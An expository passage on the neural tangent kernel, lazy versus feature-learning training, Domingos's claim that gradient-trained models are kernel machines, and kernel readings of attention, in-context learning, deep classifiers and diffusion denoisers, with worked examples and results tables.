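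The same scaling limits the error of the first-order expansion. Suppose the second derivative of σ is at most 1, the input has length 1 and the parameters move a total distance B. Sutherland shows that the error is then at most B²/(2√m). With B = 2 and m = 10,000, the bound is 0.02.

For the full result, Jacot and colleagues assume that every weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, that each layer's sum is divided by the square root of the number of neurons feeding into it, and that the layers' widths go to infinity one after another while the depth and the dataset stay fixed. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for finite ReLU networks whose layers all have the same width. The proof multiplies the network's output by a small constant so that it is close to zero before training, and it requires a width polynomial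 in the number of examples, among other quantities.

The learning rate η must also be small. Each gradient step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the error grows if η is above 2/λ. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap between a network and its first-order expansion shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Their proof requires a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel. Their experiments matched this result, and even a residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all of CIFAR-10, stayed close to its expansion. The gap grew with the size of the dataset, so more data requires a wider network.

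### Scaling, not width, decides the regime

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that a model doesn't have to be wide to train like regression with a fixed kernel. For example, suppose a model has one parameter w and output α(w² − 1), and is trained from w = 1, where its output is 0, to a target of 3. Training ends at w² = 1 + 3/α. The tangent kernel is (2αw)², so training multiplies it by 1 + 3/α, which is 4 when α = 1 but only 1.03 when α = 100. The kernel of almost any differentiable model stays nearly fixed in this way if the output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, because a tiny change in the parameters is then enough to fit the data.

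Dividing by m instead of √m gives the mean-field limit. Each neuron then contributes only 1/m of the output, so the neurons must move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width to change the output by a fixed amount. The kernel therefore changes during training, however wide the network is.

Chizat and colleagues also tested how well networks perform in the fixed-kernel regime. They trained a network with one hidden layer to fit a function of 100 inputs computed by three neurons. As they increased the size of the initial weights, pushing the network into the fixed-kernel regime, its test error rose until it matched that of the first-order expansion. Convolutional image classifiers also lost accuracy in this regime.

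Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified the infinite-width limits that arise when the weight multipliers, initial variances and learning rate vary as powers of the width. If training neither diverges nor leaves the network stuck at its starting function, the limit has either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both. The scaling in Jacot and colleagues' theorem leads to a fixed kernel, and so does the standard scaling in most software, because its learning rate has to shrink as the width grows.

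Yang and Hu also proposed a scaling under which networks do learn features, the maximal update parametrization. As *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains, it makes the updates in every layer as large as possible without the network's internal values blowing up. Its infinite-width limit outperformed both the fixed kernels and finite networks on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text, and on a test of recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The gain over fixed kernels on Word2Vec is unsurprising, because the word vectors are the features, and a fixed kernel would leave them close to their random starting values.

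*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the classification to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each parameter. It also notes that pretraining is useless in these optimisers' counterpart of the fixed-kernel regime. Pretraining helps a later task by improving the hidden layers, which hardly change in this regime.

### Infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10

In 2019 and 2020, researchers computed infinite-width kernels exactly and compared regression with these kernels directly to trained networks. Arora and colleagues did this for convolutional networks with up to 21 layers, using trained networks with 1,024 channels. Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image before the final layer. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

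| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, 10 points above the previous record for a fixed kernel. Arora and colleagues compared kernels with their corresponding networks, leaving out data augmentation and other common aids to make the comparison fair. The kernels did better than shallow networks, but deeper networks with pooling beat their kernels by 5 to 7 points. Without pooling, extra depth helped the networks a lot and the kernels hardly at all. They concluded that theory based on the fixed-kernel regime probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks.

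In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) changed one training choice at a time. Computing the kernel for a pooling network took about 1,200 GPU hours, because it compares every pixel position of every image with every other. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies for networks with the same scaling as in the theory. "Usual training" means a larger learning rate, a penalty on large weights (weight decay) and early stopping.

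| Architecture | One network, small steps | Average of 64 networks | Tangent kernel | One network, usual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61% | 71% | 67% | 77% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 81% | 85% | 77% | 82% |

Averaging the predictions of fully connected networks makes them perform as well as the kernel. This fits the formula for the trained network, in which the random initial function adds noise that averaging removes. Even a single pooling network outperforms its kernel, so it must gain something from training that the fixed kernel lacks.

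A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, but in the infinite-width limit this sharing has no effect on the output unless pooling follows. Networks without pooling show the effect of training choices most clearly. A single network trained with small steps does worse than the kernel, but with the usual training it does 10 points better. Larger learning rates and weight decay both break the equivalence with kernel regression, even in wide networks. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty on the tangent kernel pulls them towards their starting values.

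Some of the gap also came from data preparation. Evening out the variance across directions in the images raised the pooling kernel's accuracy to 83%, within one or two percentage points of the network's.

Lee and colleagues also tested the kernel that corresponds to training only the last layer, and it usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel. So training the lower layers in the fixed-kernel regime seems to add little, at least on these image datasets.

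### Tests since 2025

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested the equivalence on simulated data. They drew 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates and generated labels from a random function whose covariance was the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. They trained networks 10,000 neurons wide on two thirds of the data, predicted the labels of the rest, and repeated this 50 times.

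| Method | Error, one hidden layer | Error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel used to generate the labels, and its two-layer version | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Jacot and colleagues' tangent kernel | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Arora and colleagues' tangent kernel, without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Kernel for training only the last layer | 0.063 | 0.064 |

Adding a layer reduced the network's error by about 7%, while the errors of the tangent kernels changed by −0.1%, 0.01% and 3.4%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

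The experiment shows that these networks were not equivalent to their kernels, since equal predictions would give equal errors, but it is weaker evidence against the theory. The two-layer network trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the extra layer may not explain its lower error. The labels came from a tangent kernel, so the kernels' low errors are unsurprising. The random initial function can't account for the gap, because it would raise the expected error from 0.063 to at most about 0.09 if the networks started with the theory's scaling.

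More likely, training stopped before the networks had learned the slowest parts of the labels, or the networks' initial scaling differed from the kernels'. The formula for f_t(x) gives the kernel's prediction at any time in training, so comparing the network and kernel at the same time would distinguish these two causes.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the last-layer kernel should do badly under the theory because it describes an untrained network. But kernel regression with this kernel uses the training labels and is equivalent to training the last layer of a very wide network. Lee and colleagues had already found that it performs about as well as the tangent kernel.

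Sutherland points out that one way to check whether an ordinary network's kernel changes is to compute it at the start of training and again after 100 steps. In some settings it is very different by then. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) states that networks with the standard scaling do learn features in practice, plausibly because their width is finite and they take larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows. So a network that is wide by everyday standards can still be far from the fixed-kernel regime.

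### What the equivalence explains

The equivalence explains why gradient descent can reach zero training error even though a network's loss is a complicated function of its parameters. If the kernel stays fixed and all eigenvalues of G are positive, every component of the training error shrinks exponentially. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel makes these eigenvalues positive for distinct inputs on a sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and σ is not a polynomial.

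Components with larger eigenvalues are also learned faster. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next was 0.00108, so the second component takes about 42 times as long to learn as the first. Components with small eigenvalues are often noisier, which is a reason to stop training early. In their experiments, wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. Narrow networks learned faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

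The theory also predicts how test error falls with more data. In the fixed-kernel regime, a fully connected network learns like any other rotation-invariant kernel method, so for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, its error follows the staircase that Ghorbani and colleagues found. The theory can't explain a single trained neuron's advantage over such kernels, which comes from changing which directions of the input matter.

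## Is every network trained by gradient descent a kernel machine?

Most networks are not wide enough for their tangent kernel to stay fixed. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that a formula resembling kernel regression describes them anyway. His theorem covers any model that is differentiable in its parameters, whatever its width or architecture, if gradient descent takes very small steps.

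A kernel machine is a predictor of the form f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b. In the standard definition, the coefficients aᵢ and the offset b don't depend on the new input x. Much of the argument about the theorem concerns this condition.

### The theorem and its proof

Let ℓ′ᵢ(t) be the derivative of the loss on training example i with respect to the model's prediction, at time t in training. For half the squared error, it is the prediction minus the label. Gradient flow and the chain rule give the same equation as for the squared error, with ℓ′ᵢ(t) in place of the error. The output at any input x changes at the rate

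df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ)

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. The theory of very wide networks treats K_t as constant from here on. Domingos lets it vary and integrates both sides over the whole of training, from time 0 to T:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

The path kernel is the integral of the tangent kernel alone, P(x, z) = ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, z) dt. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the model's gradients at them pointed in similar directions during training. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by P(x, xᵢ) gives the theorem:

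f_T(x) = Σᵢ aᵢP(x, xᵢ) + b, with aᵢ = −∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt / P(x, xᵢ) and b = f₀(x)

The coefficient aᵢ is an average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel, so examples the model got wrong for a long time count for more.

### The linear case

For a linear model f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the gradient with respect to w is x, whatever the value of w. The tangent kernel is therefore always ⟨x, z⟩, and the path kernel is T⟨x, z⟩ for a constant T. The factor ⟨x, xᵢ⟩ cancels from the coefficients, so they no longer depend on x.

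In the earlier example, the training inputs 0, 1 and 2 have labels 0, 1 and 2. If w starts at 0, training on half the squared error gives w = 1 − e^(−5t), so the error at xᵢ is xᵢe^(−5t). Integrating these errors over all of training gives the three examples weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Ridgeless regression with the linear kernel gave the same weights by solving a linear system. The learned parameter is the weighted sum of the training inputs, w = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.

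### What Domingos concluded

Domingos generalises this last observation. The parameters of any model trained by gradient flow equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples, and he calls this sum a superposition of the examples. On this view, a network stores its training data in its weights and computes its output for a new input by comparing that input with every training example. This would help explain why networks can memorise whole training examples, and why their accuracy can drop quickly as inputs move away from the training data.

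He also doubts most researchers' view that deep learning discovers new representations of data. The features in the kernel are gradients of a function that a person wrote down before training, and in his view gradient descent only selects among them.

A blog post, *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), goes further and argues that the theorem lets researchers carry much of the theory of kernel ridge regression over to deep learning. (A footnote concedes that the title uses the term loosely.)

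### Coefficients that depend on the query

Domingos notes that aᵢ and b depend on x, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. This is a significant concession, because it would let us multiply and divide by a Gaussian kernel instead of the path kernel and call the same network a "Gaussian kernel machine". The theorem's content is therefore in the integral rather than the final form.

A model with two parameters shows how a training example's coefficient can depend on the query. Let f(x) = wx₁ + v²x₂, and train it from w = 0 and v = 0.5 on a single example, the input (1, 1) with label 2. The tangent kernel is x₁z₁ + 4v²x₂z₂, which is the ordinary inner product at the start. Training ends at w = 0.455 and v² = 1.545, where the kernel gives the second coordinate about six times as much weight as the first. After long training, the example's coefficient is about 2.2 times as large for the query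 (1, 0) as for the query (0, 1).

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence on x hard to interpret and prefer to leave the result as an integral. They point out that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, but the trained network is not.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, removed x from the coefficients by moving the size of the loss derivative, |ℓ′ᵢ(t)|, inside the integral that defines the kernel. If the sign of the derivative never changes during training, as with the logistic loss, each coefficient is 1 or −1. But the new kernel weights only its second input by that input's training errors. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it is generally not symmetric, so it isn't a kernel in the strict sense.

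Another fix is to describe the loss instead of the prediction. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) bounds test error using the loss path kernel, which integrates the inner product of the loss gradients at two labelled examples over training. This kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite. Under gradient flow on the whole training set, the final loss on any labelled example is its initial loss minus a sum of its kernel values with the training examples, all with the same coefficient. The formula needs the new example's label, so it can't be used to make predictions.

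### A kernel known only after training

Even the strict definition is easy to satisfy if the kernel may depend on the trained model. If a function f is nonzero at some training input x₁, then K(x, z) = f(x)f(z) is symmetric and positive semi-definite, and f(x) = K(x, x₁)/f(x₁). Every such function is therefore a kernel machine, no matter how it was obtained.

We can't compute the path kernel without first training the network. Most kernel regression theory, including the staircase result of Ghorbani and colleagues, assumes a kernel chosen before seeing the labels. Domingos's theorem also covers the single trained neuron that escapes the staircase, but the lower bound doesn't apply to this neuron because its path kernel depends on the labels. The hope in the blog post of transferring the theory to networks therefore fails in the cases where networks most clearly beat fixed kernels.

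The same dependence undermines the argument against representation learning. Courtois and colleagues note that the gradient with respect to the weights of a linear last layer is the activity of the last hidden layer. The tangent kernel therefore contains the network's internal representation, and when training changes one, it changes the other. The formula holds whether or not a network learns representations, so it can't show that networks never learn them.

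### Exact formulas for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, and the gradient can change during a step. Suppose a model's output for its only training input is w², with w = 1, a label of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 2 and the gradient of the output is 2, so one step raises w by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, to 1.4. The output rises by 0.96, from 1 to 1.96. The tangent kernel at the start of the step is 2 × 2 = 4, which predicts a rise of only 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8. The prediction is too low because the gradient grows from 2 to 2.8 during the step.

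Courtois and colleagues proved that for discrete steps the total error of this kind is of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes, so halving the learning rate roughly halves the error for a fixed total training time. The error is zero for a linear model. They also extended the theorem to networks with several outputs, where the kernel value for each pair of inputs is a matrix (10 by 10 for a classifier with ten classes).

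Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the error with a formula that is exact for finite networks and finite steps. They average the gradient at the new input along the straight line between the parameters before and after each step, but keep the training gradient at its value from the start of the step. In the example, the average gradient is 2.4, and 0.1 × 2 × 2 × 2.4 = 0.96, as required.

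This gives one kernel machine per training step, and the network is their sum. Bell and colleagues can merge them into a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant. For classifiers, they keep the derivatives constant by treating the log-softmax, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss is then minus the output for the correct class, and its derivative is always −1. This doesn't work for squared error, where the derivative shrinks as the fit improves.

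The construction also requires the network to start with the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The kernel must treat training inputs and new inputs differently, because it averages the gradient for one and not for the other. A new input identical to a training input can therefore have a different kernel value.

Bell and colleagues tested the formula on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. The kernel's predictions matched the network's closely with 200 gradient evaluations per step, but did not match them well with a single evaluation, which amounts to applying Domingos's formula to finite steps. This is evidence against Domingos's expectation that small learning rates would make the approximation good in practice.

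Most networks now train on small batches with optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) proves that the path formula still holds on average over the random batches, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. With momentum, past gradients also count, with a weight that fades over time, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's share of the inner product. The proofs assume smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks except within regions where the same neurons stay active. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) adds the next correction, a version of the kernel weighted by the curvature of the loss. Random batches add a further term that depends on the noise in the gradients.

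*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the predictions of networks trained with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step (weight decay). The prediction is the network's initial output, plus a contribution from each training example at each step, plus a weight-decay term that is not attributed to any example. With 100 gradient evaluations per step, the formula reproduced every classification decision of three small networks. With ten, it reproduced 99.7% and 99.8% of decisions for two image classifiers but only 75% for a transformer trained on modular addition.

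### Tracing predictions to training examples

Writing a prediction as an exact sum over training examples seems to offer a way to find out which examples caused it. Eichin and colleagues split each example's contribution further, by parameter and by training step. They tested the parameter scores by deleting the lowest-scoring weights of a small image classifier. With 70% to 99% of its weights removed, the classifier was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains the network, and its outputs stayed closer to those of the original.

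The full set of scores has one entry for every combination of step, parameter, training example and output. A network with a million parameters and ten outputs, trained for 10,000 steps on 50,000 images, would have 5 × 10¹⁵ scores, so in practice researchers add them up as they go or sample some of the steps.

The contributions also don't measure how predictions would change if we trained without an example. Suppose we train a linear model f(x) = wx on two copies of the same example, the input 1 with label 1. The path formula assigns half of the final w = 1 to each copy. If we remove one copy and train to the end, w is still 1, and the remaining copy accounts for all of it. The split isn't unique either. Bell and colleagues point out that a different route between successive parameter values, such as moving along one coordinate at a time, gives a different kernel with the same predictions.

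To estimate the effect of removing an example from one training step, a method has to follow the change through all later steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with the real effect, measured by retraining. The table shows how well the estimated and real rankings of examples agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. All the networks were trained with AdamW. One estimation formula assumes plain gradient descent on batches, and the other follows AdamW's actual updates.

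| Network and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the estimates were still poor at large learning rates. The estimates also got worse the longer training continued after the removal. This happens because each step uses a first-order approximation, and the errors accumulate.

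TRAK, another widely used method, replaces the network with a kernel machine, then estimates the effect of leaving out training examples. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, found that its approximations can cause significant errors but still separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. A rough kernel description can therefore help find the most important examples even when its estimates are inaccurate.

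### Does a kernel machine only match nearby examples?

Domingos's explanation of why networks are brittle assumes that a kernel machine works only near its training data, which is true of a narrow Gaussian kernel but not of kernel machines in general. The simplest counterexample is the linear kernel, which continues a straight line far outside the hull of the training data. Its value for the training input 2 is 4 with itself and 20 with the new input 10, so the value is larger for the more distant input.

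The path kernel compares inputs by their gradients rather than their positions, as Domingos stresses. His example is a sine wave, whose peaks can be arbitrarily far apart and still have similar gradients. For f(x) = a sin(ωx + φ), the derivatives with respect to a, ω and φ at any peak are 1, 0 and 0. Since these are the same at every peak, a training example at one peak affects the prediction at every other peak as much as at its own, at that moment in training. This fits poorly with his explanation of brittleness, which relies on distance from the nearest training example.

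Experiments on small networks show that gradient similarity only sometimes follows distance. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a smaller disc inside it. The 100 training points most similar to a query under the normalised tangent kernel were close to, but not the same as, the 100 nearest by ordinary distance. When the task was to separate two halves of the plane, most of the similar points shared the query's label. Bell and colleagues trained a network on three clusters of points in 100 dimensions and found that its kernel values were not proportional to distance. In most directions, the values were higher at points farther from the training data.

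Predictions far from the data can be wrong even where kernel values are high. Bell and colleagues' network was also more confident in those regions, although it had no examples there. Whether a network extrapolates well depends on the kernel it has learned and on the task, and Domingos's theorem doesn't address either. Courtois and colleagues accept his inference and support it with a network that learned to fill in shapes but failed on unfamiliar ones. That failure is evidence about the kernel this network learned, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

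## Which parts of deep networks are Nadaraya-Watson averages?

Domingos's theorem expresses a network's prediction as a sum over its training examples, but the coefficients change with the input. Some components of modern networks are closer to a kernel method, because they compute a Nadaraya-Watson average or something near it. These components differ in what they average and in how closely they match the Nadaraya-Watson form.

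| Component | What it averages | Kernel | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Value vectors of the tokens in the context | Exponential of a learned inner product | Identity |
| Learning from examples in a prompt | Labels of those examples | Inner product of internal summaries | Approximation in an idealised model, analogy in real ones |
| Infinitely wide and deep classifier | Labels of the training examples | Depends on the activation function | Limit |
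| Diffusion denoiser with the lowest possible training loss | Training images | Gaussian, as wide as the noise | Identity, but trained networks depart from it |
| Expert routing | Outputs of the experts | Exponential of a router score | Analogy |

### Attention

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word (a token). Its attention layers pass information between tokens. Each layer multiplies every token x by three learned matrices to get a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The output for x is

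Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) W_V xᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, z) = exp(⟨W_Q x, W_K z⟩ / √d_k)

where d_k is the number of coordinates in a query. Softmax is the name for taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The formula is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with value vectors in place of labels. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, wrote attention in this form, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, stated the equivalence as a theorem.

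The sum is over tokens in the current context, not training examples. In a model that generates text, it includes only the current token and earlier ones. The training data affect the result only through the three matrices, which determine which tokens count as similar and what information they pass on.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output always lies inside the vectors' convex hull. The network as a whole can leave this hull because each layer combines several heads, adds the result to the original token and applies further nonlinear layers.

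The attention kernel is usually asymmetric. Suppose W_Q leaves vectors unchanged, W_K maps (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to zero, and we ignore the factor √d_k. The kernel value is then e ≈ 2.72 from token (1, 0) to token (0, 1), but 1 in the other direction. This is useful in language, where a pronoun's meaning depends more on its noun than the noun's meaning depends on the pronoun. An asymmetric function is not a kernel in the strict sense, so the theory of kernel ridge regression doesn't apply. But the Nadaraya-Watson formula needs only positive weights, and Sun and colleagues point out that statisticians have long used asymmetric kernels in it.

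Attention is also close to a Gaussian average. For a query q and a key k, ⟨q, k⟩ = ½(‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − ‖q − k‖²). The factor containing ‖q‖² appears in every term and cancels, so each token's weight is proportional to

exp(−‖q − k‖² / 2√d_k) · exp(‖k‖² / 2√d_k)

The first factor is a Gaussian kernel, and the second gives more weight to tokens with long keys. If all keys have the same length, attention is exactly a Nadaraya-Watson average with a Gaussian kernel.

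Tsai and colleagues tested other kernels in small transformers. They scored German-English translation by overlap with human translations (BLEU, higher is better) and next-word prediction by perplexity (lower is better). The symmetric versions use the same matrix for queries and keys.

| Kernel | BLEU, asymmetric | BLEU, symmetric | Perplexity, asymmetric | Perplexity, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
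| Inner product | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |
| Squared inner product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Asymmetry made little difference in these models. The plain inner product probably failed because it can be negative, so the denominator can come close to zero. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) likewise treats softmax as one of a family of attention rules, each defined by a positive kernel. Approximating the kernel with random features makes computation grow linearly with text length instead of quadratically.

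Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan cite classical results showing that a Nadaraya-Watson average with a fixed kernel needs a number of points that grows exponentially with dimension, which in high dimension is far more than any context contains. Attention can avoid this problem because training fits W_Q and W_K, which can pick out the few directions that matter.

Linear attention drops the exponential and the denominator, which takes less compute and leaves the output Σᵢ vᵢ⟨kᵢ, q⟩, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values. The weights can be negative and needn't sum to one, so the output isn't an average. Sun and colleagues proved that this output equals the prediction of a linear model that starts from zero and takes one gradient step towards mapping each key to its value.

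### Examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a prompt without changing their parameters. If the prompt contains a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review, the model usually continues with the right label. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models do this by averaging the labels in the prompt, with more weight on examples similar to the new input.

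Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor of text from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a word at each step. A matrix T_x describes how reading a passage x changes the probabilities of the hidden states, and the probability of each label is a linear function of T_x. The kernel between passages x and z is an inner product of the entries of T_x and T_z, weighted by the inverse of the entries' covariance matrix in the training text.

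A version with single numbers shows why this works. Suppose each input is a number t, the average of t² is s, and the label is at for some unknown a. With the kernel K(t, u) = tu/s, the average of K(t, tᵢ) · atᵢ over many examples is (at/s) · s = at, which is correct. The predictor needs to know s but not a. (The theorem's formula also divides by the sum of the kernel values. In its setting they average about one, so this changes little.)

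The ideal predictor uses the covariance of its whole training text, not that of the current task. The difference between the two covariances causes an error that more examples can't remove, while the rest of the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n examples. The kernel can also be negative, as tu/s is when t and u have opposite signs, so even the ideal prediction isn't strictly an average.

Han and colleagues then looked for such an average inside GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 448 attention heads. They averaged the labels in the prompt using each head's attention weights and compared the result with the model's answer. On film reviews, the best head agreed with the model 89% of the time. Across six tasks, the head that did best overall agreed in 62% to 82% of cases. These figures overstate the support for the theory, because five of the six tasks had only two labels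 and the researchers chose the best of 448 heads.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. On the task of deciding whether a sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither, GPT-J was right 38% of the time, and the best overall head agreed with it 62% of the time. That head could be right only where GPT-J was right (38% of cases) or where the two disagreed (another 38%), so its accuracy could be at most 76%, but it is reported as 81%. The agreement and accuracy figures must come from different heads or different data.

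The theory explains why prompts work better when their examples resemble the new input. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain why the order of the examples affects a model's answers, since a weighted average doesn't depend on order. They also acknowledge that it can't explain why models often answer correctly when the labels in the prompt are random, which an average of those labels could not do.

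*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that the kernel structure in language models emerges without anyone enforcing it, and instead builds kernel regression explicitly into a model for tables.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) applies kernel ridge regression to whole contexts rather than to the examples within a prompt. Each training input is a context made of input-output pairs from one linear task followed by a new input, and the label is the correct output for that new input. The paper argues that comparing these contexts with a fixed kernel is enough for in-context learning. Success at learning from a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model averages over the prompt's examples.

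### Infinitely deep classifiers

In one limiting case, a whole network averages the labels of its training examples. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, studied fully connected classifiers in the fixed-kernel regime, with labels −1 and 1 and inputs of length 1 with no negative coordinates. They left out the random initial function and took first the width and then the depth to infinity. The result depends on the averages of the activation function σ(u) and its derivative σ′(u) over a standard Gaussian u.

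| Average of σ(u) | Average of σ′(u) | Limiting classifier | Example of σ(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Any | Majority vote of all training labels | ReLU |
| Zero | Zero | Label of the nearest training input | (u² − 1)/√2 |
| Zero | Not zero | Nadaraya-Watson with a singular kernel | (u³ + (√6 − 3)u)/√12 |

When the average of σ′(u)² is exactly 1, Radhakrishnan and colleagues establish the majority-vote result only for activation functions that earlier work had analysed, including ReLU.

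The three classifiers come from how a deep network transforms the inner product z of two inputs. Starting from z, each layer applies the same function ρ to the similarity from the layer before, where ρ(z) is the average of σ(u)σ(v) for Gaussian variables u and v with correlation z.

For the activation (u² − 1)/√2, ρ(z) = z², and the tangent kernel after L layers is a constant times z raised to the power 2^L. If a new input has inner products of 0.9 and 0.8 with two training inputs, the kernel value for the nearer one is 43 times larger after five layers and about 10⁵² times larger after ten. In the limit of infinite depth, the prediction depends only on the nearest training input's label. For ReLU, applying ρ repeatedly drives all pairs of different inputs towards the same kernel value, so the training examples all get equal weight in the limit.

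The third example has ρ(z) = (z + z³)/2. When z is near 0, each layer halves it. When z is near 1, each layer doubles the gap 1 − z. For two very similar inputs, z therefore stays near 1 for about log₂(1/gap) layers. It isn't halved in those layers, so the final kernel value is larger by a factor of about 1/gap. The gap is half the squared distance between the inputs, so the kernel grows like the inverse square of that distance, which makes it a singular kernel with exponent 2.

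Kernel regression normally inverts the matrix G of kernel values between training inputs, which Nadaraya-Watson doesn't do. As depth grows in the nearest-neighbour and singular cases, an input's kernel value with itself becomes far larger than its values with other inputs. G is then almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so inverting it doesn't change the sign of the prediction. The predicted class is therefore the sign of Σᵢ yᵢK(x, xᵢ), which is also the sign of the Nadaraya-Watson average.

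A singular kernel without a cutoff is consistent on a d-dimensional space when its exponent is d. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give a cubic polynomial activation that produces this exponent for each d ≥ 2, and the example above is the case d = 2.

These results are rigorous, but they describe networks far from those in use. The outputs shrink towards zero, so only their sign is informative and the limit cannot be used for regression. ReLU, one of the most popular activations, leads to a classifier that ignores its input. Convergence is also logarithmic in the number of examples. If the error falls like 1/ln n, halving it requires squaring the size of the training set, such as going from a thousand examples to a million.

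### The exact diffusion denoiser

In a diffusion model, the training images serve as both inputs and labels. The network receives a noisy image, x = xᵢ + σ · noise, and learns to predict the clean image xᵢ with a squared-error loss. At any particular x, the loss adds up the squared errors ‖D − xᵢ‖² of the output D over all training images. Each image's weight is the probability density of the noise that would turn it into x. For Gaussian noise this is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). Setting the gradient with respect to D to zero gives

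D(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) xᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

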